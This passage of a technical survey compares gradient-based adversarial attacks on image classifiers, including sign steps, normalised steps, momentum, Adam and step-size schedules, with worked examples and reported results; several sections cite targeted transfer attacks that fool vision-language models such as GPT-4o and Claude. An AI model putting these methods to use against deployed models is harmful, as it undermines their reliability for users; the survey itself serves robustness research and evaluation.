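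Their alternative keeps the gradient's direction but gives the step the same L2 length as the sign step. In the example, the step is (1.67α, −0.42α, 0.21α), and its gain is 0.0072α, compared with 0.0055α for the sign step. This doesn't contradict the derivation above, because the first pixel now moves by more than α. The threat model allows that as long as the pixel's total change stays within ε. Once pixels reach the ε limit, clipping distorts this step too, and Cheng and colleagues argue only qualitatively that it stays closer to the gradient than the sign step does.

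*Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* makes the related point that the sign function allows only eight directions in two dimensions. The number of directions seems less of a problem than the angle between the sign step and the gradient, because a CIFAR-10 image has 2³⁰⁷² sign patterns even without zeros, and the sign step can still be 37 degrees away from the gradient.

Another objection, from Zhang, Karjauv and colleagues in *Is FGSM Optimal or Necessary for L∞ Adversarial Attack?*, is that taking signs amplifies entries close to zero, whose signs are the least reliable when the gradient is noisy. Suppose an error of −0.001 changes the example's last entry from 0.0005 to −0.0005. That pixel's movement then changes from 0.125α to −0.125α under L-infinity normalisation, and from α to −α under the sign step.

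This mistake barely weakens a white-box attack with an L-infinity budget, because the pixel hardly affects the loss and moving it doesn't reduce how far the other pixels may move. It could weaken a transfer attack more, because the same pixel may have a larger effect on the target model's loss than on the loss of the model that supplied the gradient.

Sign steps don't always use the full perturbation budget either. Zhang and colleagues ran ten sign steps of 1.6 with ε = 16, on the scale from 0 to 255, so a pixel that always moved the same way could reach the limit. On average, pixels ended up only about 3.2 from their original values. Many of them probably reversed direction between steps.

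### White-box comparisons

Few published experiments remove only the normaliser from an untargeted attack. The nearest is by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, who compared three updates over seven steps:

- ordinary PGD with sign steps;
- PGD with raw gradient steps, projected after each one;
- raw gradient steps on a hidden perturbation that can grow beyond ε. They compute each gradient at the clipped image but add it to the unclipped perturbation, and they clip the result at the end.

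They tuned the step size separately for each update, trying 0.2ε to 2ε for sign steps and 1 to 30,000 and above for raw steps. The table shows accuracy under attack for some of the adversarially trained models they tested.

| Dataset and model | Budget | Sign | Raw, projected each step | Raw, unclipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 44.5% | 42.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 16/255 | 14.2% | 19.1% | 13.4% |
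| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28 | 16/255 | 21.1% | 20.7% | 20.6% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50 | 4/255 | 42.0% | 42.6% | 41.9% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50 | 8/255 | 19.4% | 21.8% | 19.0% |

Projected raw steps were weaker than sign steps in 15 of the 19 combinations of model and budget, and stronger in the other 4. The largest gap was 4.9 points, on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at 16/255. Unclipped raw steps matched or beat sign steps in every combination, by at most 1.2 points.

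Yang and colleagues argue that sign steps outperform projected raw steps because they move the pixels further. On one CIFAR-10 model, 86.9% of pixels were at the edge of the budget after seven sign steps, compared with 59.1% after seven projected raw steps. They support this explanation with a theorem about a small network, in which the upper bound on each step's gain rises with the size of the change, but a higher bound doesn't guarantee a larger gain. Their third update gave the strongest attack with only 70.6% of pixels at the edge, so an attack's strength doesn't depend only on how much of the budget it fills.

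Sign steps began at a random point, while raw steps began at the original image. This difference probably had little effect, because when Yang and colleagues swapped the starting points on one model, no result changed by more than 0.2 points.

The advantage of unclipped raw steps also shrinks as the attack takes more steps. Yang and colleagues replaced the first two of 100 Auto-PGD steps with unclipped raw steps, and accuracy fell by at most 0.33 points on any of the 11 models.

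These results suggest that a white-box attack loses little effectiveness by using sign steps instead of an alternative with a well-tuned step size. They are weaker evidence about normalisation itself, because removing the sign function both restores the proportions between pixels and lets the step length vary with the gradient's size. Yang and colleagues did not test an L2-normalised or L-infinity-normalised version, which would have separated the two effects.

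Raw gradient steps may work less well against confident models. In their transfer experiments, Yang and colleagues computed attacks on a normally trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-50. With perturbations limited to 8/255, ten projected raw steps fooled that model on 79.0% of images, compared with 98.8% for sign steps. The gap could be due to raw steps stalling on images the model classified confidently, but the step size may also have been tuned for transfer rather than for fooling this model.

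The other two comparisons are less informative about untargeted white-box attacks. Cheng and colleagues report success rates near 100% on the source model with or without the sign function, too high to show a difference. Zhang and colleagues found a difference, but mainly for targeted attacks. They divide the gradient by its mean absolute value, so the average pixel moves as far per step as it does with a sign step. This raised targeted success from 91.2% to 96.2% against ensembles of three normally trained ImageNet models, and from 80.8% to 91.9% against ensembles of eight models that included adversarially trained ones.

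Part of that gain could come from a longer step. Dividing by the mean turns the example gradient into (2.18, −0.55, 0.27), which is 31% longer in L2 than the sign vector. Zhang and colleagues used the same α for both updates, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a better direction from that of a longer step.

### Transfer comparisons

Transfer results depend much more on the update. Cheng and colleagues ran ten untargeted steps with ε = 16 on 1,000 ImageNet-style images. With sign steps, 29.4% of the perturbations computed on Inception v3 also fooled Inception v4. Steps in the gradient's own direction, scaled to the same L2 length as the sign steps, raised this to 41.9%. The average improvement across several source and target models was 9.8 percentage points.

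They also tried an adjustable scale, set so that the pixel with the K-th smallest gradient magnitude moves by exactly α. Pixels with larger gradients move further, up to the edge of the budget. If K equals the number of entries (268,203 for these images), no pixel moves by more than α and the update is exactly L-infinity normalisation.

The best settings were lower, at K = 120,000 for normally trained targets and 200,000 for adversarially trained ones. Exact L-infinity normalisation probably did worse because its steps are too short for this schedule. With ten steps of ε/10, only a pixel that has the largest gradient entry at every step can move the full ε.

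With K = 120,000, transfer from Inception v3 to Inception v4 rose to 48.7%. But Cheng and colleagues chose K by its success on the target models and left the sign attack's step size fixed at 1.6, so some of this extra gain may come from tuning. The version that matches the sign step's length was not tuned this way.

Zhang and colleagues report a similar pattern for targeted attacks, which rarely transfer. Success on a normally trained model left out of the ensemble rose from 0.8% with sign steps to 5.0% when they divided by the mean. Against adversarially trained models, it stayed near zero with either update. Adding two techniques that improve transfer by varying and shifting the input raised success against these models to 11.1% with sign steps and 37.1% without them.

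Dropping the sign function isn't enough on its own to improve an attack. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, 54.5% of perturbations computed with sign steps on an ImageNet ResNet-50 fooled a normally trained DenseNet-121 at ε = 8/255. The rate was 24.3% for projected raw steps and 59.4% for unclipped raw steps. Cheng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both kept a normaliser when they removed the sign function, which may be why their attacks improved while projected raw steps did worse.

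The results differ somewhat for adversarially trained targets. At 16/255, perturbations from the same source fooled one such target, a PreActResNet-18, 34.0% of the time with sign steps, 37.7% with projected raw steps and 38.2% with unclipped ones.

### Separating direction from length in minimum-norm attacks

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, rather than working within a fixed budget, so it has to control the perturbation's length as well as its direction. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack does this by minimising ‖δ‖₂² plus C times a misclassification loss. The attack fails if C is too small and produces a larger perturbation than necessary if C is too large. Rony and colleagues found that the best C ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across MNIST images, so the attack has to search for C separately for each image.

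Their own attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm, removes C by handling direction and length separately:

1. Start with no perturbation and a radius of 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, scale it to L2 length α and add it to the perturbation.
3. If the current image already fools the model, multiply the radius by 1 − γ. Otherwise, multiply it by 1 + γ.
4. Rescale the perturbation so that its L2 length equals the radius, then clip the pixels to valid values.
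5. Repeat from line 2 for a fixed number of steps, and return the smallest perturbation that fooled the model.

The gradient changes only the perturbation's direction, because line 4 resets its length. The length depends only on whether the attack is currently succeeding. Near the closest adversarial example, the length alternately grows and shrinks, and each pair of steps multiplies it by 1 − γ². With γ = 0.05, each step changes the length by 5%, but a pair reduces it by only 0.25%, so the search is finer than the individual steps.

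Rony and colleagues normalise the gradient because its length varies so much under cross-entropy that a fixed step size is hard to choose. Their untargeted attack performed better than the Carlini–Wagner attack on 1,000 ImageNet images and took less than 10 minutes, compared with over 35 hours. The improvement can't all be attributed to normalisation, because the new attack also uses a different loss and avoids the search over C.

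L-infinity normalisation, which divides each gradient by its largest absolute entry, suits attacks that try to change as few pixel values as possible. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) uses it in an untargeted white-box attack that minimises the number of changed values, known as the L0 norm. The step size starts at 1.0, the full range of a pixel, and shrinks over time. After each step, the attack resets to zero every change smaller than a threshold, which starts at 0.3.

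Without clipping to valid pixel values, a first step with the example gradient gives changes of size 1, 0.25 and 0.125. The threshold removes the two smaller changes, leaving one changed pixel. A sign step would give three changes of size 1, and the threshold would keep them all.

Cinà and colleagues use the normaliser to make the update independent of the gradient's size and the choice of step size independent of the number of pixels. L2 normalisation does only the first. A typical entry of a vector with L2 length 1 is about 0.018 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.0026 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. A threshold of 0.3 would usually remove almost all the changes made by an L2-normalised first step.

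### A label-universal attack with unit L-infinity steps

The attack of Akhtar and colleagues also divides by the largest entry, but it is targeted, looking for one perturbation that makes a model assign a chosen wrong label to any image of a particular class. Each update uses a random batch, half from that class and half from others, and aims to push the first half towards the wrong label while keeping the second half correctly labelled.

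Akhtar and colleagues keep running averages of this combined gradient and of its square. They divide the first average by the square root of the second, pixel by pixel, as in the Adam optimiser. Then they scale the result so that its largest entry is 1, which is one brightness level on the 0 to 255 scale. They add this to the perturbation and project the sum.

They don't take the sign of the ratio here, explaining that this would cancel the effect of the second average because dividing by a positive number never changes an entry's sign. Scaling by the largest entry preserves that effect.

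The proportions that survive, however, are those of the ratio, not the gradient. At the first update, after the usual correction for averages that start at zero, each nonzero entry of the ratio is +1 or −1, so the update is a sign step. In later updates, a pixel whose gradient stays small but constant has a ratio close to 1 in size, while one whose gradient is large but keeps changing sign has a ratio near zero. The attack therefore moves a pixel furthest when its gradient is consistent from batch to batch, whether or not that gradient is large.

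## Momentum and why gradients are normalised before they are added up

Most of the updates compared so far use only the current gradient. An attack with momentum keeps a running sum of past gradients and moves along that sum. Momentum clearly helps attacks transfer between models. There is much less evidence that it also makes white-box attacks stronger, partly because most of the experiments left almost no room for improvement.

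### Heavy-ball momentum

The basic method dates from 1964 and takes its name from a heavy ball that keeps rolling when the slope changes. For an attack that climbs the loss, with gradient gₜ at step t, it is

mₜ = μmₜ₋₁ + gₜ, xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + αmₜ.

The decay factor μ sets how much weight the attack gives to past gradients. *On the Convergence of an Adaptive Momentum Method for Adversarial Attacks* (Long, Tao and colleagues) also gives the original form of momentum, xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + αgₜ + μ(xₜ − xₜ₋₁), in which each step includes μ times the previous step. The two forms are equivalent if the step size is constant and nothing limits the perturbation.

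Suppose one pixel's gradient alternates between +1 and −1 while another's stays at 0.1. Without momentum, the first pixel moves ten times as far per step but returns to its starting value every two steps. Momentum with μ = 0.9 strengthens the steady gradient, which builds up to 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, and damps the alternating one to swings of ±1/(1 + 0.9) ≈ ±0.53.

The running sum also gives the attack inertia. If the second pixel passes a small peak in the loss and its gradient changes to −0.1, the sum stays positive for six more steps, so the attack keeps increasing the pixel's value. This helps if a higher peak lies ahead but otherwise overshoots. Some variants shrink the step over time to limit overshooting, and Auto-PGD combines a momentum term with its automatic step size.

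### The momentum iterative fast gradient sign method

Dong and colleagues combined momentum with the sign step and named the result the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM). With budget ε, T steps and decay factor μ, it goes like this:

1. Set α = ε/T, set the running sum g₀ to zero and start at the original image.
2. Compute the gradient ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y).
3. Divide the gradient by its L1 norm.
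4. Multiply the running sum by μ and add the normalised gradient: gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)/‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁.
5. Take a step: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁).
6. Return to line 2 until T steps are done.

With μ = 0, the attack is the basic iterative method. With μ = 1, the running sum is the unweighted total of all the normalised gradients. Because α = ε/T, no pixel can move further than ε, and a pixel reaches that limit only if it moves the same way at every step. For an L2 budget, the attack divides the running sum by its L2 norm in line 5 instead of taking its sign.

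### Why the normaliser comes before the sum

Taking the sign in line 5 removes the scale of the running sum, but it can't correct an imbalance between the gradients in it. For example, three successive gradients might have L1 norms of 0.000001, 0.0001 and 0.1, with μ = 1.

| Step | L1 norm of the gradient | Share of an unnormalised sum | Share of a normalised sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.001% | 33.3% |
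| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.1% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 99.9% | 33.3% |

A pixel might account for 50% of the first gradient's L1 norm and 40% of the second's, both pointing up, and 60% of the third's, pointing down. Its normalised sum is 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.3, which moves the pixel up by α, whereas its unnormalised sum is about −0.06, which would move it down by α.

Without normalisation, earlier gradients contribute little to the sum while the gradients are growing, as they usually do when an attack on the cross-entropy loss nears the decision boundary. If the gradients shrink instead, one large early gradient can dominate the sum for the rest of the attack.

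Dong and colleagues say that any norm would work in line 3. That is right if the gradients are all about equally concentrated, because changing the norm then multiplies every term by roughly the same constant, and taking the sign removes that constant. The choice of norm matters if some gradients are spread over many pixels and others are concentrated in a few.

Take an evenly spread gradient, (1, 1, 1, 1), and a more concentrated one, (−3, 0, 0, 4):

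- Dividing each by its L1 norm gives a sum of (−0.18, 0.25, 0.25, 0.82), so the first pixel moves down.
- Dividing each by its largest absolute entry gives (0.25, 1, 1, 2), so the first pixel moves up.

L1 normalisation gives both gradients a total weight of 1, while L-infinity normalisation gives the spread gradient a total of 4 and the concentrated one 1.75. This could matter for vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, describe the gradients of these models as spike-like. L-infinity normalisation would give the spikiest gradients the least weight in the sum.

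### Transfer results on ImageNet

Dong and colleagues tested MI-FGSM on 1,000 ImageNet images that all seven of their models classified correctly. They used ε = 16 on the scale from 0 to 255, ten steps and μ = 1. They computed gradients on each of the four normally trained models in turn. The other three models had been trained partly on adversarial examples made for other models. The table shows untargeted success rates for perturbations computed on Inception v3.

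| Model tested | One sign step | Ten sign steps | Ten sign steps with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (white-box) | 72.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 4.8% | 4.1% | 7.8% |

Momentum roughly doubled transfer, and it kept transfer to normally trained models high as the number of steps rose from one to ten. Transfer to adversarially trained models remained low until the attack used several source models at once. With six source models and 20 steps, momentum raised success on one adversarially trained model left out of the ensemble from 18.7% to 40.3%. An ensemble version of the attack won both the targeted and untargeted tracks of a 2017 competition held with the NIPS machine learning conference.

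In the test used to choose μ, which covered values from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, transfer from Inception v3 rose to a peak near μ = 1 and then fell. Large values may do worse because they give the earliest gradients the most weight. At μ = 2, each normalised gradient counts twice as much as the next, so after ten steps the first has a weight of 512 and the other nine have 511 between them. The attack then largely repeats its first step and behaves more like FGSM.

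This experiment supports momentum for transfer attacks. It can't show a white-box gain, because ten sign steps without momentum already made Inception v3 misclassify every image. On the other three source models, white-box success was 98.6% to 99.9% without momentum and 98.5% to 99.9% with it.

### White-box comparisons below the ceiling

Momentum had more room to improve some of the ensemble attacks in the same paper. These attacked three normally trained models at once, leaving out a fourth, and combined the three by averaging their losses, output probabilities or logits. Each cell gives white-box success without momentum, then with it.

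| Model left out | Average of losses | Average of probabilities | Average of logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 93.8% → 97.0% | 95.1% → 97.1% | 99.7% → 99.6% |
| Inception v4 | 93.9% → 96.1% | 95.5% → 97.1% | 99.8% → 99.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 96.2% → 97.4% | 97.1% → 98.0% | 99.5% → 99.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 98.2% → 98.8% | 99.9% → 99.8% | 99.6% → 99.6% |

The largest gain, 3.2 points, amounts to 32 images out of 1,000, which is more than chance would plausibly produce, while the gain of 0.6 points amounts to only six.

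Averaging the logits without momentum beat averaging the losses with it in every row, so momentum seems to have partly compensated for a weakness in the loss. When an attack averages losses, each model's gradient is scaled by its own factor of 1 − p_y. A model the attack has already fooled therefore gets more weight than one that still assigns the true label a high probability. The running sum may help by preserving directions from earlier steps, when other models had more weight.

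These results are the clearest signs in this experiment that momentum helps white-box attacks. They come from undefended models under a large budget, so they are weak evidence of how much momentum would lower the measured robustness of an adversarially trained model.

### Escaping local maxima or averaging out reversals

Dong and colleagues attribute the better transfer to momentum, which they say helps the attack escape poor local maxima. By this they mean unusual regions where points fool the source model but not other models. The term usually refers to points where an attack gets stuck without fooling the model, although another allowed point would fool it. That meaning doesn't fit here, because nearly all of their attacks without momentum succeeded on the source model.

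Their evidence is that successive updates point in more similar directions with momentum. But they also suggest that steadier updates make the total perturbation larger in L2, which could improve transfer by itself. This is plausible because, with α = ε/T, a pixel can reach the limit ε only if all its steps go in the same direction. Ten such steps with random signs would move a pixel about 3.9 on average. Zhang, Karjauv and colleagues measured only 3.2 without momentum, so their pixels may have reversed more often than chance would predict. A fairer test of escape would compare perturbations of equal L2 length.

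Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) made more detailed measurements in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization*. They compared gradients from different steps of an attack using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity between individual gradients was nearly zero, but the running sums of the gradients became much more similar to one another after a few steps.

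This increase doesn't show that the attack found a better direction, because running sums share most of their terms. If all the gradients were perpendicular and equally long, the cosine similarity between the sum of the first s gradients and the sum of the first t would be √(s/t). That gives 0.58 for steps 1 and 3, and 0.89 for steps 8 and 10, a difference of 0.32. Wang and colleagues report a difference of nearly 0.3 for these pairs, which is about what unrelated gradients would produce.

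Even nearly perpendicular gradients can share a weak common direction, and averaging them then helps a great deal. If any two gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.05, a single gradient has a similarity of about 0.22 to the common direction, while the sum of ten has about 0.59. This improvement doesn't depend on escaping a local maximum.

Zhao and colleagues found nearly perpendicular gradients in targeted transfer attacks on vision-language models. At each step, the attack they examined takes a random crop of the source image and makes its features resemble those of a crop from a target image. They fixed the target crop, computed gradients for two source crops, and compared the gradients where the crops overlapped. The gradients' similarity fell below 0.1 when the overlap was less than 80% of the total area the two crops covered. When both the source and target crops changed from step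 to step, the similarity was close to zero.

They blame much of this on the fixed grid of patches in vision transformers, since even a small shift changes which pixels fall in which patch. A ResNet-50, which doesn't cut the image into such patches, gave much more consistent gradients. Zhao and colleagues treat each gradient as a common direction plus noise from the particular crop, and they interpret momentum as a way to average out that noise. If the noise has variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between crops, the variance of an average of K gradients is at most

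σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K)ρσ².

For ten crops, the bound is 0.1σ² if the noise is uncorrelated and 0.55σ² if ρ = 0.5.

Their improved attack also averages gradients from ten crops within each step. This reduces noise but adds no momentum, because the attack computes all ten gradients before it moves the image. The table shows the attack's success on two OpenAI models with either kind of averaging removed.

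| Version of the attack | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 58% | 68% |
| One crop per step | 44% | 57% |
| No momentum | 46% | 70% |

Averaging within a step helped on both models, but momentum helped on only one. With 100 image pairs, the two-point difference on GPT-6 Astra could easily be noise. The momentum component also includes per-pixel scaling, so removing it may have changed more than the averaging across steps.

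On balance, the measurements fit the averaging explanation better than the escape explanation. However, random crops add noise that the original MI-FGSM doesn't have, since its gradients differ from step to step only because the image has moved. Comparing the final loss on the source model with and without momentum would test the escape explanation more directly.

### Nesterov momentum

Nesterov momentum computes the gradient at the point where the existing momentum would carry the attack, rather than at the current point. Li (2021), in *Adversarial examples attack based on random warm restart mechanism*, rewrites it as ordinary momentum plus a correction:

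mₜ = μmₜ₋₁ + gₜ + μ(gₜ − gₜ₋₁).

The correction is based on the assumption that a gradient that has just increased will keep increasing. Li reports that the new attack has a higher average success rate than ordinary PGD, but it also restarts repeatedly and varies its step size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Nesterov momentum.

The Nesterov version of MI-FGSM, called NI-FGSM, computes each gradient at xₜ + αμgₜ, where gₜ is the running sum. The size of the normaliser matters here even if all the gradients are equally concentrated, because the look-ahead term αμgₜ is added without a sign function that would remove its scale. With L1 normalisation and μ = 1, the running sum before the tenth step has an L1 norm of at most 9. If α = 1.6, the look-ahead moves the 268,203 pixel values of an Inception v3 image by at most about 0.00005 brightness levels on average, which should hardly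 change the gradient.

Yet Wang and colleagues found clear differences between the two attacks. Using NI-FGSM instead of MI-FGSM raised the success rate of attacks transferred from Inception v3 to Inception v4 from 44.4% to 52.1%, and raised white-box success on Inception-ResNet v2 from 98.1% to 99.1%. The most likely explanation is that the code divides the gradient by the mean of its absolute entries instead of their sum, which doesn't affect MI-FGSM but makes NI-FGSM's look-ahead 268,203 times longer.

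In *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026) designed a newer variant for universal perturbations, which have to work on many images. They argue that past gradients can be misaligned with the current direction, so they combine the current gradient with the previous one and an average of gradients estimated at several simulated future steps. Their equation adds the future gradient but their pseudocode subtracts it, so the actual update is unclear.

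### Momentum initialisation

MI-FGSM starts with an empty running sum, so its first steps get little benefit from averaging. Wang and colleagues fill the sum before the attack begins:

1. Take five exploratory MI-FGSM steps, each ten times the usual length, and clip the image to the budget after each one.
2. Keep the running sum but discard the altered image.
3. Run the usual ten steps from the original image, starting with the saved sum.

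The long exploratory steps collect gradients from a wider region than the attack normally visits. The transfer success rate from Inception-ResNet v2 to Inception v3 rose from 58.7% to 73.9%, while transfer to adversarially trained models hardly changed. White-box success was already at least 98.1% and rose by at most 0.4 percentage points. The initialised attack computes 15 gradients instead of 10, so part of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

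The saved sum also makes the early updates more consistent with later ones. The difference in similarity fell from nearly 0.3 without initialisation to below 0.1 with it. Perpendicular gradients would again produce almost the same result, since five extra terms in every sum reduce the predicted difference from 0.32 to 0.065.

Wang and colleagues found a much larger white-box gain on a video classifier with a one-step attack. FGSM fooled the classifier 77.2% of the time, and the initialised version 100%. But the initialised version computes several gradients before that step, and ordinary PGD with the same number of gradients might have done just as well.

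### Adam

Adam, which Akhtar and colleagues adapted for their attack, combines momentum with a separate normaliser for each pixel. Its running averages of the gradient and of its square are

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ, vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ².

Adam corrects its running averages of the gradient (m) and the squared gradient (v) for starting at zero, then moves each pixel by α · m/√v. With β₁ = β₂ = 0, this is the sign step, as Long and colleagues point out. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses Adam, as Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017) note in *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*.

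MI-FGSM normalises each gradient before adding it, while Adam averages the raw gradients and normalises afterwards, so large gradients still outweigh small ones in Adam's average. Suppose one pixel's gradient is 0.000001, then 0.0001, then 0.1, with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99. Its third update is 0.637α. Reversing the signs of the first two gradients changes that update only to 0.635α, so they have almost no influence on it.

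Adam can still work well in practice. Zhao and colleagues compared three updates in their targeted transfer attack.

| Update | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step | 98% | 46% | 90% |
| Sign step with momentum (MI-FGSM) | 96% | 57% | 87% |
| Adam | 99% | 67% | 97% |

Adam had the highest success rate on all three models, while momentum with the sign step beat the plain sign step on only one. Adam both averages gradients across steps and scales each pixel's update separately, so its advantage may not come from momentum.

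### Convergence theory

Long and colleagues (AAAI 2024) say that MI-FGSM had no convergence analysis. Proofs for heavy-ball momentum often require μ to fall towards 0 or rise towards 1 over time, but attacks keep it constant. Sign steps can also fail to reach the optimum, even on some convex problems, and the heavy-ball proofs don't cover how the sign function and the clipping interact.

They therefore prove a result for a new attack, AdaMSI-FGM. It replaces the sign with division by the square root of each pixel's average squared gradient, and it sets the momentum factor at each step to

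βₜ = sₜ₋₁/(sₜ + 1), where sₜ = λ^(t/2) · ‖gₜ‖₁ and 0 < λ < 1.

Let f = −J, so the attack minimises f, and let x* be the best allowed image. By the theorem, the total shortfall after T steps, Σ[f(xₜ) − f(x*)], grows no faster than √T. The average shortfall per step therefore falls at least as fast as 1/√T, and taking four times as many steps halves the bound.

The proof assumes that f is convex, that the gradients have bounded L1 and L-infinity norms, and that the step size shrinks over time. It doesn't require the gradient to change smoothly.

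The hardest assumption to accept is that f = −J is convex. It fails even for a linear classifier, where the cross-entropy J is convex in the input and f is therefore concave. If f were convex, every local optimum would also be global, and the attack would have no poor local optima to escape. The bound also doesn't show a benefit from momentum. Long and colleagues note that the worst-case rate stays the same when momentum is removed by setting λ = 0.

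Their experiments also used a constant step size, which the convergence theorem doesn't cover. The new attack transferred better than MI-FGSM to adversarially trained models in all 12 combinations of source and target, by 0.4 to 5.4 points. Results on normally trained targets were mixed. The new attack's white-box success was lower than MI-FGSM's on all four source models, by 0.6 to 2.8 points.

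## Sensitivity to the step size

Long and colleagues proved convergence for a step size that shrinks over time, but ran their experiments with a constant one. Most sign-based attacks also use a constant step size. Its value matters because the step size α alone determines how far each pixel moves in a sign step. If α is too small, the attack runs out of steps before it reaches the edge of the budget, and if it is too large, the attack repeatedly overshoots the points it is searching for.

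### Where sign steps can land

Suppose an attack starts at the original image and takes T sign steps of size α = ε/T, as MI-FGSM does. If k of a pixel's steps go in the opposite direction to the rest, the pixel ends (1 − 2k/T)ε from its original value. With T = 10, one reversed step leaves it 0.8ε away, three leave it 0.4ε away, and five return it to its original value.

This schedule is also slow to reverse a pixel's perturbation when the gradient changes sign permanently. If the gradient is positive for seven steps and negative for the last three, the perturbation ends at +0.4ε, although the latest gradients point towards −ε.

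A random start requires longer steps because a pixel that begins at −ε has to travel 2ε to reach the opposite limit. The step size α must therefore be at least 2ε/T, or 0.2ε for ten steps. A larger α leaves some margin, and the projection removes any overshoot.

At α = 2ε the behaviour changes. Each pixel's allowed range is 2ε wide, so a step of that length takes it to or past a limit from any starting value, and the projection leaves it at exactly +ε or −ε. Leaving aside zero gradients and the limits at black and white, every step lands on a corner of the box of allowed images. The update becomes

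xₜ₊₁ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)).

This is the fast gradient sign method applied to the original image x, with the gradient taken at the latest corner. The attack may still find an adversarial example by moving from corner to corner, but it never tests an image in between.

A very large raw step followed by projection also puts every pixel at a limit of the budget. Pixel i moves by α|gᵢ| before projection, so this happens once α reaches 2ε divided by the smallest gradient magnitude. For the gradient (0.004, −0.001, 0.0005) and ε = 8, that requires α = 32,000. The projection then removes the proportions between pixel changes that the raw step was meant to preserve. In the projected raw attack of Yang and colleagues, most pixels ended at a limit, so the attack already behaved partly like a sign attack.

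### Why a constant sign step does not settle

Between these extremes, the attack can reach the region where the loss is highest but can't stop there. In a one-pixel example with ε = 8, the loss peaks when the pixel has changed by 3 and falls off evenly on both sides. The attack starts at 0 and takes ten sign steps.

| Step size α | Path of the pixel's change | Distance from the peak after ten steps |
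|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, … | 2.0 |
| 0.8 (ε/10) | 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2, 2.4, 3.2, … | 0.2 |
| 2 (ε/4) | 2, 4, 2, 4, … | 1.0 |
| 8 (ε) | 8, 0, 8, 0, … | 3.0 |
| 16 (2ε) | 8, −8, 8, −8, … | 11.0 |

More steps would help only with α = 0.1. With the other values, the pixel alternates between the same two positions for as long as the attack runs.

A sign step moves pixel i as far as a gradient step of size α/|gᵢ| would, which explains the bouncing. Near a smooth peak the gradient approaches zero, so this equivalent step size grows without limit where it should shrink. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (Tao, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to *Adapting Step-size*, attributes the instability of sign-based attacks to this growth.

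The threshold is exact for a quadratic peak. If J = −½(δ − 3)², the gradient's size equals the distance d from the peak, so a gradient step brings the pixel closer only if its step size is below 2. A sign step of size α moves the pixel as far as a gradient step with step size α/d. When d is less than α/2, this equivalent step size exceeds 2 and the sign step takes the pixel further from the peak. With α = 2, this happens within 1 of the peak.

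A smaller α narrows the bounce, but sign steps can also fail through their direction. Tao and colleagues cite a proof that they need not converge even on simple convex problems. Two pixels are enough for an example. Let a and b be their changes, and let

J = −|a − b| − ½|a + b|,

which is highest at a = b = 0. Start at a = 3, b = 1. The gradient is (−1.5, 0.5), so the sign step lowers a and raises b by the same amount, and a + b stays at 4. If a falls below b, the signs swap and the sum still doesn't change. The attack can get to a = b = 2 at best, however small its steps. A raw gradient step lowers a by three times as much as it raises b, so the sum falls.

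### Steps that decay

In a transfer experiment, Tao and colleagues computed untargeted perturbations on a ResNet-50 with ε = 16/255 and tested them on Inception v3. The success rate of the basic iterative method was 37.1% with 2 steps and 15.5% with 20.

They suggest that the sign steps overshoot or oscillate around the optimum. But because α = ε/T, the step size shrank as the number of steps grew. On the 0–255 scale, it was 8 in the two-step attack and 0.8 in the twenty-step attack. If the sign of each step were random, pixels would end an average of 8 levels from their original values after two steps and only 2.8 after twenty. The twenty-step attack may have transferred badly partly because its perturbation was smaller.

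At ten steps, the attack still had 99.7% success on the source model, which supplied the gradients. In their supplementary material, Tao and colleagues describe the fall from 37.1% to 15.5% as overfitting, meaning that further steps fit the perturbation to the source model and make it work less well on other models. This is different from failing to converge on the source model's loss, so the fall is no reason to use fewer steps in a white-box test.

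Their remedy, which they call monotonically decreasing coordinate-wise step sizes, changes the last part of MI-FGSM:

1. Update the running sum of normalised gradients, with a momentum factor that fades over time.
2. For each pixel, find the largest absolute value that its running sum has had so far. If that value is below 1, use 1 instead.
3. Divide the pixel's current sum by that number, multiply by α and move the pixel by the result.
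4. Clip the image to the budget.

The divisor never decreases, so the step size applied to each pixel's sum never increases. If a pixel's sum is 0.8, then 2, then 1.5, then 0.5, the pixel moves by 0.8α, α, 0.75α and 0.25α, whereas MI-FGSM would move it by α every time.

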